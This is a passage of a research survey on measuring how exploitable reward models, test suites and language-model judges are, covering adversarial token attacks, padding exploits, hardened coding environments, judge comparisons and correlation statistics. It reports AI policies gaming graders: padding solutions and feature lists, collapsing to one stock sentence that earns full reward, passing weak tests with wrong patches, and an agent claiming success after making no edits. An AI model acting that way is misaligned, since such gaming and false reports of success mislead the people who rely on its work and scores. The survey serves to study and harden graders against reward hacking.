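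The gap could be due to chance. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so if the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easy, nearly every model would do better on them. Agreement among models therefore adds little evidence. In the revision, Rajan compared the gap with the gaps for randomly chosen sets of tasks of the same rated difficulty. These random sets produced a gap at least as large 8% of the time. Without the three tasks that Rajan had flagged by mistake, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, which random sets matched or exceeded 25% of the time.

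Sonnet 5.5 found more exploitable tasks, and the gap for these is 28.6 points. Random sets of tasks almost never reach that gap, even when they also match the size of the reference fix, so chance and small fixes are unlikely to explain it. But some tasks may have tests that are easier to pass, whether with a correct patch or an exploit. The gap is 27.1 points for the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could get any patch accepted, right or wrong. Rajan compared the exploitable tasks only with random sets containing equally many of these 32 tasks, and 9% of those sets had a gap of at least 28.6 points. Combining three runs of the attacker gave a clearer result. The gap was 30.9 points for tasks exploitable in at least two runs, and only 1.4% of matched random sets reached it. Exploitability therefore seems to explain a modest part of the gap.

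Memorisation could also contribute. When Rajan withheld the reference fix, 31% of the attacker's passing patches were still the same as that fix. The model may have seen the fix in training, or the shortest patch that passes may often be the right one. A model that remembers a fix can solve the task honestly and can also write a faulty variant more easily, so memorised tasks might look both easy and exploitable.

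A higher score on weak tasks doesn't show that the passing patches are wrong, so someone has to inspect the patches. Rajan inspected solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Among 873 solutions that were not copies of the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input described in the task. No person labelled the solutions, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second model reviewer agreed on most of those and judged others wrong too, so the rate is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

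### The volume around an exploit

If an exploit still scores well after small changes, an optimiser doesn't have to find it exactly. Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure this for the token sequences they had optimised to raise the scores of wrong solutions. They varied each sequence, plotted the process reward model's scores as a surface, and calculated the volume under it, then did the same for random sequences. The last column below shows how much the optimised tokens changed the average score of solutions to eight new problems.

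| Process reward model | Tokens added | Volume, optimised | Volume, random | Score change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 100 | 1.49 | 0.69 | +0.62 |
| Skywork-7B | 100 | 1.03 | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 1.57 | 0.42 | −0.04 |

The results for Skywork-1.5B fit the idea well. The volume around 100 optimised tokens was more than twice the volume around random ones, and the same optimised tokens tripled the scores of new solutions. But the Qwen model had the largest volume of all, and the tokens optimised for it did not transfer to new problems. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's weaknesses are specific to individual solutions.

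A simpler explanation is that the volume under a surface is large wherever scores are generally high, whether or not anyone has found an exploit. The 100 optimised tokens lowered the Qwen model's scores for wrong solutions, so the attack failed even though the volume around it is large. The contrast with random tokens is also misleading, because most of it comes from random text lowering the score. Going from one token to 100 raised the volume around optimised sequences only slightly, from 1.42 to 1.57, but reduced the volume around random sequences from 1.42 to 0.42.

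The volume also has no natural denominator. A surface shows what happens when the tokens vary in two directions, but a sequence of 100 tokens can vary in far more. The graders' scores also mean different things, because Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success and Qwen looks for the first wrong step. Comparing their volumes is therefore doubtful even over the same range.

Training with GRPO exploited both Skywork-1.5B and the Qwen model. With Skywork-1.5B as the grader, reward rose while accuracy stayed near zero, and Tiwari and colleagues attributed 43% of the gain to style. They had the trained policy's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The starting policy scored 0.25, so rephrasing removed 0.17 of the 0.40 gain.

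With the Qwen model as the grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence is a negligible part of the space of possible outputs, which shows that even a tiny exploitable region can make a grader useless for training if the policy readily reaches it.

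### Counting types of attack

Researchers can list ways to fool a grader and count how many work, instead of measuring the exploitable region directly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the grader. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. But when the alteration removed hedging, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

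Different graders also fail on different types of altered input. Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but kept the old solution, which lowered the Qwen model's average score by 0.85 and Skywork-7B's by 0.45. When they removed the question, the Qwen model's score fell by only 0.07.

The share of attack types that succeed is easy to change by redefining the types. Suppose two of ten types succeed, giving 20%. If a researcher splits one of the successful types into five that all succeed, the share rises to 6 out of 14, or 43%, with no change in the grader.

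Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out what such a count can and can't guarantee. They edited correct solutions to school mathematics problems to make the final answer wrong. The *exploit gain* is the amount by which such an edit raises the grader's score. If a correct solution scores 0.70 and the edited one scores 0.78, the gain is 0.08. An edit that lowers the score, or leaves the answer correct, has a gain of zero.

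They defined five kinds of edit: adding a confident conclusion, padding the solution with steps that appear to check it, using authoritative mathematical language, replacing the answer with a nearby number, and repeating the wrong answer. Each kind has five strengths, which gives a grid of 25 cells. A search for the single highest gain tends to return many versions of one trick, so they used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the highest-gain edit found in each cell. It repeatedly picks one of these edits, changes its kind or moves its strength by one level, and tests the result. They ran 45 tests per problem.

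A report that such a search covered 90% of the cells could mean three different things:

- A cell is *visited* if the search tested at least one valid edit there.
- It is *exploited* if at least one of those edits raised the score.
- It is *repaired* if, after the developer has retrained the grader, there is a proven upper limit on the gain from any edit in that cell.

The last condition is much harder to meet, because a new search that finds no exploit doesn't prove a limit.

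### Why coverage bounds the average but not the worst case

Suppose a share ρ of the cells is repaired, with no gain above ε in any of them. Let u be the largest gain possible in the other cells, including any increase that retraining caused there. Taking the highest gain in each cell, Shihab and Afrin prove that

average over cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)u, and

worst case ≤ the larger of ε and u.

With 24 of 25 cells repaired to a limit of 0.02 and u = 0.9, the average is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.9, or about 0.055. The worst case can still be 0.9, because ρ doesn't appear in the second formula. A better proof couldn't lower this bound, because if every cell starts with the same gain and the developer repairs all but one, the last cell keeps its full gain however many cells there are.

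To illustrate the point, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew every cell's severity, with the worst set to 1. They simulated a search and treated every cell it reached as repaired:

| Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

At 96% coverage, the worst case was 0.62, compared with about 0.04 if it had shrunk in proportion to the uncovered share. The average also has a weakness: it gives every cell equal weight, although a policy may produce one kind of error far more often than another. Exposure takes this difference in frequency into account.

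A guarantee about the worst case has to use distance. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest one that the developer has audited. Let L be the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. If every audited attack has a gain of at most ε, then

worst case ≤ ε + L × r.

The proof is that every possible attack lies within r of an audited one, and the gain can rise by at most L × r over that distance.

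Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on a real grader. They counted two different kinds of edit as 1 apart and each level of strength as another 0.25, set ε to 0.02, and used the largest L in their data, 0.46. Auditing their top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave a limit of 0.48 each time, because at least one kind of edit was left unaudited and r stayed at 1. Auditing all 25 brought the limit down to 0.02. By the same arithmetic, auditing just five cells, the middle strength of each kind, would make r equal to 0.5 and the limit 0.25, which is better than they got with 20.

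They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee. The largest observed L may be lower than the true L, two edits in the same cell can differ greatly, and the grid leaves out kinds of attack that nobody listed. A guarantee would need a way to measure the distance between complete attacks, including the problem and the exact wording, and a limit on how fast the score can change over that distance. It isn't clear that anyone could establish either for ordinary text.

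### How scoring rules and thresholds change the count

Developers need a rule for combining a process reward model's step scores into a single score. On 107 problems, Shihab and Afrin found 44 exploits of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when they averaged its step scores, but only one when they used the lowest. The 44 exploits covered 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294.

The difference comes from padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of a, adding m steps with an average score of b changes the overall average by

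m(b − a)/(k + m).

If four steps average 0.6, adding four empty "checking" steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75. The minimum can't rise, because the original lowest step is still there. A control experiment supports this explanation and shows that persuasive language was unnecessary. When Shihab and Afrin replaced the persuasive edits with mechanical ones, they found 47 exploits with step scores averaged, and all of them used padding without content.

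Using the minimum step score doesn't make a grader safe, because an edit can rewrite the weakest step. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with this same Qwen model, and their policy still learned its one-sentence reply. On a set of harder problems, Shihab and Afrin found 41 exploits with the average and still found 19 with the minimum, although the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

Counting exploits can be misleading when the gains are small. With averaging, the search against another grader, from the RLHFlow project, found 645 exploits and filled all 25 cells, so the share of successful attack types was 100%, compared with 40% for the Qwen model. But the largest gain was only 0.005, less than one-fiftieth of the largest for the Qwen model, and a threshold of 0.01 would have reduced the count to zero. For the Qwen model, 16.8% of problems had an exploit of any size, but only 3.7%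 had one with a gain above 0.1.

Coverage also depends on the search method. With the same number of tests per problem on the Qwen model, a search for the single best exploit filled 12% of the cells, MAP-Elites filled 40%, and random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each filled 48%. On such a small grid, MAP-Elites had no advantage over the two simpler methods that filled 48%.

### What repair changed

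To test whether fixing known exploits shrinks the exploitable region, Shihab and Afrin searched for exploits on 53 problems and fine-tuned the Qwen model to score the original solutions above the exploits. They searched 54 other problems for exploits before and after the fine-tuning. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training run, but the largest gain fell by less than half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

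The repaired grader was also better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, although its scores estimated correctness less accurately. The grid made no difference to the repair. Training on random attacks, on attacks from the systematic pass, or on only the strongest attacks each left exploits on 2 of the 54 problems, and training without attacks had no effect. The repair used only padding exploits, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing one kind of attack protects against another.

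### What would settle the question

These measures are of little use to a developer unless they predict what training will do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the share of accepted answers that are wrong predicts the results of training. Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a newer set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each problem from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and calculated the problem's *leakiness*, the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the newer ones. Zhang preregistered the main predictions, then trained the model with GRPO on 250 problems, five times with each set of tests.

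Leakiness predicted where the original tests would reward wrong programs (Spearman correlation 0.80). On the 77 leaky problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. But these errors did little measurable harm. After 400 steps, models trained on the newer tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out problems than models trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

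Part of the reason is that the newer tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 48% were actually wrong. The wrong programs had little in common. The largest group contained 55 programs, all different, and its share of the rewards did not grow during training. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the policy also learned little from ordinary mistakes, but the trigger word "python", which it could use on every question, destroyed its accuracy. Whether an error is reusable may therefore matter more than how many errors the grader accepts.

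Zhang's experiment covers small models and short runs, so the first step would be to repeat it with larger models and longer training. Experimenters would also need to vary the number of wrong answers a grader accepts independently of how reusable those answers are. In tasks with few enough possible answers to score them all, they could calculate the region's true size and compare it with all four measures and with the loss of gold reward after training. If graders with equally large regions caused very different losses, size would be the wrong thing to measure.

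## Ranking graders against an order known in advance

A measure of exploitability can itself be wrong, so researchers need a way to test it. One way is to assemble graders whose order from weak to strong is clear from how they were built, and see whether the measure recovers that *intended ordering*. Experimenters obtain such an order in four main ways, each of which rests on an assumption:

| Source of the order | What it assumes |
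|---|---|
| Planting defects in a sound grader | A larger defect leads to more exploitation |
| Repairing a faulty grader step by step | Each repair removes exploits without adding new ones or rejecting correct work |
| Pairing a weaker judge with a stronger one | The judge that does better on fixed answers also holds up better under optimisation |
| Pairing an original environment with a hardened one | The hardening closes real gaps, and the count of exploits is equally complete in both |

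### Planted defects

Planting gives experimenters the most control, especially when they can compute the true reward exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A policy must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out which features mattered in every case and score each explanation exactly.

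The team degraded this exact grader in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each grader's *selection error*, how often it prefers the worse of two prepared explanations. The policy's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | True reward after training |
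|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The three misreading graders have an obvious order, and both selection error and true reward rank them in that order. Across different kinds of defect, selection error and damage no longer give the same order. The grader that checks only the decision ranks explanations no better than chance, yet it did less damage than the grader that checks whether the named features are enough. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so the decision-only grader gave its answers equal rewards, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The grader that checks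 the features gave full marks to any list that included the deciding ones, so the policy learned to pad its lists.

An intended ordering is therefore safest when the graders have the same kind of defect in different amounts. Even then, the order carries over to new settings better than the size of the effect does. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten further runs with different software, models and settings. The grader reduced true reward in all ten, clearly so in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

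Counting errors can also give the wrong order. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) builds verifiers for a set of 64 prompts. Each verifier accepts exactly one wrong answer per prompt, but the number of prompts that share the same wrong answer varies. The verifiers all have the same false-positive rate, so a measure based on that rate would rank them equally. Yet sharing can either increase or reduce how much the policy exploits them. Experimenters who want to order graders by their shared errors would first have to find out which effect sharing has.

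### Successive repairs and hardened environments

Repairing a grader produces an ordered series of versions, since each should be stronger than the last. The order is more credible if it is tested independently of the repairer. Zeng and colleagues did this by attacking the repaired verifiers with stronger models than the one that had repaired them. But neighbouring versions may be equally strong. In the fuzzing study, for example, the check for contradictory answers removed no false positives.

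A repair can also make a grader too strict, so that it silently blocks legitimate solutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) therefore adds a solver to its cycle of attack and repair to catch such repairs.

In Thaman's comparison of an original environment with a hardened one, the 87.7% cut in the exploit rate was a fall of 5.7 percentage points, from 6.5% to 0.8%. Honest work did not suffer noticeably, since the rate of successful tasks was 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Thaman also tried each of the four defences alone:

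| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected grading code and strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Nobody could have ranked the single-defence environments against each other in advance, but each should rank between the original and the fully hardened environment, and all of them do. The defences' separate reductions add up to 131%, so they must block some of the same exploits.

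This ordering is less artificial than one built from planted defects, because the original environment copies common practice and Thaman did not weaken it. The exploit count is less certain, because it relies on rules that detect known types. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but that only rules out a miss rate above about 6%, which is nearly as high as the original exploit rate. If hardening pushed agents towards unfamiliar exploits, the rules might miss them.

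An alternative is to count every output that the original grader accepts and the hardened one rejects. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also requires a known exploit in the submitted code, because the hardened grader may reject a submission for unrelated reasons. This makes each confirmed case more certain but again limits the count to known exploits.

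The exploit rate also depends on the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the original environment, so a comparison using only those two models would have shown a tie. Task difficulty also affects the rate. When Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat, all 13 models exploited them more often. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for instance, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A measure of the grader alone should have stayed the same, because the weaknesses had not changed.

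### A weaker and a stronger judge

Language-model judges are hard to degrade or repair in a controlled way, so experimenters often compare two existing ones. But the judge that does better on fixed answers may be easier to exploit, as the more accurate verifier was in the exposure experiments.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge checking answers against rubrics. They compared the judges with a reference panel of three frontier models from different companies. On answers from the untrained policy, the weaker judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the stronger judge.

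Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, weighted by their value in the rubric, that all three panel members reject. If a judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects eight, the rate is 40%. With the weaker judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend and stayed below 30% in both fields.

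Over all of training, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one. On the untrained policy's answers, its error rate was only two to four times as high. The two comparisons count errors slightly differently, but the fixed test seems to have ranked the judges correctly while greatly understating the gap between them.

Both judges made nearly the same mix of errors. About a third of the wrong credits were for meeting only part of a criterion, another third were for content the answer never stated, and the rest were for loose matches, such as a related but different concept. The judges therefore differed mainly in how often they erred, so they resemble two graders with the same planted defect at different strengths.

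However, the method partly guaranteed this result, because Mahmoud and colleagues chose the stronger judge for its agreement with the panel and then used disagreement with the panel to count exploits. HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, provides a more independent check. On it, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run.

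They also used the two judges to test a measure that needs no reference. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the stronger judge, the gap shrank until the end of training, but with the weaker judge it stopped shrinking or began to grow midway, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The measure correctly distinguished the judges in both subjects, but that is only two comparisons.

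### A correct order from a broken grader

Another way to test a grader is to check whether it ranks models of known strength in the right order. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from the company's own code. The agent accepts a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five percentage points and every pass rate lies between 10% and 85%.

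To see whether these checks would catch a bad grader, the team rescored the same patches with five deliberately broken graders. The four models fall into three tiers, so five pairs of models have a known order.

| Grader | Pass rates: top tier / middle tier / bottom tier | Pairs in the right order by average score |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73% / 65%, 71% / 64% | 5 of 5 |
| Length of the patch only | 65% / 54%, 58% / 54% | 3 of 5 |
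| Agent's own account, without the code | 96% / 94%, 96% / 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Patch without the reference solution | 100% / 98%, 100% / 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Pass mark lowered to 10 out of 100 | 100% / 98%, 98% / 98% | 5 of 5 |
| Reference solutions shuffled between tasks | 0% / 0%, 0% / 0% | 0 of 5 |

The length-only score barely tracked capability, with a Kendall correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.91 for the real grader. But the grader that relied on the agent's own account ordered every pair correctly. It failed the checks only because its scores were saturated, meaning that nearly everything passed. With a pass mark of exactly 94, it would have met them.

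The likely reason is that stronger models complete more tasks and these agents mostly reported their work honestly. None of them had trained against the grader. In a separate demonstration, Shahidi and colleagues had an agent make no edits and then claim success. A grader that could also see what the agent had done gave it a pass rate of 0%. A grader that reads only the agent's account couldn't check the claim, so it could rank honest agents perfectly and still be among the easiest to exploit.

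The real grader also failed the unchanged checks in this comparison. It met the five-point margin on only three of the five pairs, because few of the 52 tasks separated the models. Before rescoring, the team had set a more lenient rule, which the real grader passed and all five broken graders failed.

Saturation can also make an order meaningless. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, gave each model 32 attempts at every coding problem and counted a problem as solved if a judge accepted any of them. Under each of two judges, an untrained model scored above 95%, which left almost no room for improvement. The two judges ranked three trained versions of that model differently, but the gains behind those rankings were at most 1.4 points.

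### When the reference is wrong

A test of a measure is only as reliable as the reference it uses. Fetanat fixed the formula for a "hackability index" and a threshold for success before evaluating any models, but the surviving evidence could not support the test. An audit had found that the program that scored code never ran some of its tests. Every fault could only turn a failure into a pass, and three training runs had used the faulty scores as rewards.

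*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that agreement among judges cannot reveal an error they share. This limits the advantage a panel seems to have over a single reference, which is that its members can correct one another. Suppose three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9. If its true quality is 8, their errors are −1, 0 and +1, and the average is right. If its true quality is 5, their errors are +2, +3 and +4, and the average is 3 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish them.

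Adding judges doesn't remove the shared part either. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With σ² = 1, four independent judges would give a variance of 0.25. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.625, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5.

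Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside reference, but noise in that reference looks just like a shared error. If all three judges correctly give an answer 8 and the reference gives it 6, every judge appears to be 2 points too generous.

Two references with independent errors remove this artefact. Suppose the panel is always right, and each reference is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Against one reference, the panel's apparent error is always 1 or −1, so the estimated variance is 1 although the true variance is 0. The estimate with two references multiplies the two apparent errors instead of squaring a single error. The product is 1 when the references err in the same direction and −1 when they err in opposite directions. These cases are equally likely, so the product averages 0, the true variance. If the references always erred in the same direction,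 the product would always be 1, and so would the estimated variance.

In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two independent references at the same noise level gave 0.623. Real references may not work as well. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and their errors may not be independent.

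Independent noise in the reference makes graders harder to rank but does not favour any of them. If two graders have error variances of 0.2 and 0.4, measuring them against a reference with noise of variance 1 gives 1.2 and 1.4. The order is still right on average, but a small sample could easily reverse it. Errors that the reference shares with one grader are more serious because they favour that grader, and a grader with exactly the same errors as the reference would have a measured error of zero.

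The rubric study contains a shared error of this kind, because the training judge and the panel used the same rubrics. The panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and the trained policy had learned to write longer answers with more false claims. Without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale after training with the stronger judge and by 2.26 with the weaker one, so the stronger judge still ranked higher, as intended.

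### Who chooses the defects?

Critics can object that this kind of test is circular because the people who design a measure also choose which defects to rank. They can choose only defects they have thought of, and their measure is most likely to detect those.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, planted 567 single faults in correct solutions, and its tests caught 550 of them (97.0%). The paper calls this figure optimistic because the benchmark's designers had used the same faults to find and fix weak tests.

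Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, measured how many faults chosen by an outsider their tests would catch. The tests, for software that keeps chat sessions consistent, had passed the usual validation by accepting a correct program and rejecting one that contained every known fault. But they missed a program that lacked only its check for duplicate events, because another safeguard stopped the duplicates in every test case. Xu and Tao added a test for this and froze the set. An outside reader who had not seen the test inputs then specified ten new faults, and the tests caught five.

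Three of the five missed faults changed nothing on any test input, and the other two corrupted internal data that no test examined. Xu and Tao then added inputs that exposed all five, but they do not count this as a new success rate because they already knew what to look for. The original rate of five out of ten does not estimate how well the tests catch ordinary faults, because the reader was trying to defeat the tests.

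Researchers who measure exploitability can use the same remedy by freezing the measure before someone else plants the defects. They can also test whether the measure predicts an order that played no part in its design. The benchmarks from Shahidi and colleagues needed this test because their agent had adjusted most of them until the chosen Claude models ranked in the expected order. On new tasks, the finished benchmarks also ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4 (65.8% against 60.5%), although no GPT model had been a test subject during construction. The original orderings are unlikely to be due to chance, because random data passed the checks in at most 1.4% of simulations, even with five attempts.

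A test can also use naturally occurring cases instead of planted ones. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared its reward-hacking score with outside auditors' rulings on 90 agent runs. The score was computed without those rulings, and it flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. Such a test must also count false alarms, because a score that flagged every run would catch all 11.

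When researchers have to plant exploits, they can ask people to judge whether the exploits look natural. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three experienced engineers rated artificial exploits for realism. Such ratings address the complaint that planted exploits are contrived, but they can't show that the list of exploits is complete. Some exploits can't be planted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that any model asked to support a claim can invent a reference, so experimenters can't add or remove the opportunity to do so.

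### What a convincing validation would contain

A convincing validation would test graders with several levels of the same defect, because a random ordering is correct half the time for two graders but only once in 120 times for five. The validation would also include graders with equal false-positive rates but different effects on training, and graders that should tie, such as the same grader used on easy and hard tasks. The researchers would fix the measure first, then let outsiders choose the defects.

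The researchers would then confirm that each defect changes which outputs the grader accepts, that the chosen policy can produce those outputs, and that correct work still passes. Next, they would optimise a policy against every grader with the same search effort and check whether the gold reward falls in the expected order. The gold reward should be exact, or come from two references that work in different ways, such as a program and human experts. They would report the size of the gaps as well as the order, and whether any scores were saturated. They would then repeat the test with another policy.

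Arunkumar and colleagues come closest to ranking graders against an order known in advance. They used an exact reward, varied the amount of one defect in steps, trained policies against every grader, and registered their predictions before the replications. But they chose the defects themselves, trained no policy with more than 4 billion parameters, and used a task small enough for a computer to list every case.

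## Which correlation to report

Most checks on exploitability measures produce a correlation, either between benchmark scores and trained policies or between a measured ranking and an intended one. Papers report different coefficients, often without explanation. The choice of coefficient usually matters less than how many items the correlation covers and where those items came from.

### Four coefficients

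For values xᵢ and yᵢ with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula for the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Some studies report r² instead. Squaring removes the sign, so a measure that ranks graders backwards can have the same r² as one that ranks them correctly. Squaring also makes weak correlations look weaker. The 16 test designs that Kim and colleagues compared with γ had r² values between 0.01 and 0.94, which correspond to absolute correlations of about 0.1 to 0.97.

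The Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and applies the same formula to the ranks. If n items have no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The Kendall correlation counts pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D).

Without ties, Kendall's τ is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a grader that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a τ of 0.5. The AUROC that Lyu and colleagues used for predicting exploits is also a pairwise accuracy, but only over pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern.

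Suppose five graders have the intended order A, B, C, D, E, and a measure returns A, C, B, D, E. B and C are each one place out, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and Spearman is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so Kendall is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both values result from the same mistake, so a paper that reports a Spearman of 0.9 has not found a better measure than one that reports a Kendall of 0.8.

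Kendall and Spearman can also compare two rankings differently. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, the orders B, C, D, E, A and C, B, A, E, D each get four pairs wrong, so Kendall is 0.2 for both. Spearman is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because squaring the rank differences penalises moving A from one end to the other. This extra penalty is useful if confusing the strongest grader with the weakest would be a serious error.

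Pearson depends on the values themselves, so it gives more weight to extreme ones, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains in a guide to comparing model and human ratings. If Pearson is much higher than Spearman, a few items at the ends of the scale may produce most of the correlation. For example, among the nine strong reward models tested on RewardBench 2, one low scorer produced much of the correlation with best-of-16 results.

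A constant error doesn't change any of these coefficients, so a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount can still correlate perfectly with true quality. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), one judge had the higher Spearman correlation with the true reward on 56 shopping tasks (0.41 against 0.37), but the other had the lower average error (0.29 against 0.34). The difference in error is statistically clear, while the difference in correlation is small for 56 tasks.

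### What ties do

Spearman gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. For Kendall, the usual correction is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second.

If a measure only sorts graders into safe and unsafe, even the best possible split of five graders, such as labelling the two strongest safe and the other three unsafe, gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.87 and a Kendall correlation of 0.77. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compares automatic judges with Russian-speaking experts, warns that in small samples ties both cap Spearman and make it unstable.

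Gamma, one of several alternatives listed in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), leaves out tied pairs. It would be 1 in this example, but also for a measure that ranked the strongest grader first and tied the other four. A high gamma therefore means little unless the share of tied pairs is reported with it.

If every item ties, the formulas give zero divided by zero, so researchers have to choose a convention. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which correlates two rankings of the answers to each prompt, counts the correlation for a completely tied group as 0. If 40% of prompts tie completely and the others average 0.5, that convention gives an overall average of 0.3, while dropping the tied prompts gives 0.5. Neither convention is wrong, but readers need to know which one a paper used.

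### How often chance does as well

Five graders have 120 possible orders. One is perfect and four differ from it by a single neighbouring swap, so a random order does at least as well as the one in the example 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time. One more mistake would put the result above the conventional 5% limit. The table shows how high Spearman has to be to stay within that limit:

| Graders compared | Spearman needed |
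|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.56 |

With three graders, even a perfect order proves little, because it turns up by chance one time in six.

The limit also assumes that the researcher chose one measure in advance. Someone who tries 16 unrelated measures on the same five graders has a 49% chance that at least one reaches 0.9. Even a correlation that is unlikely to arise by chance can leave the strength of the relation uncertain. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. With only nine graders, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.49 to 0.97.

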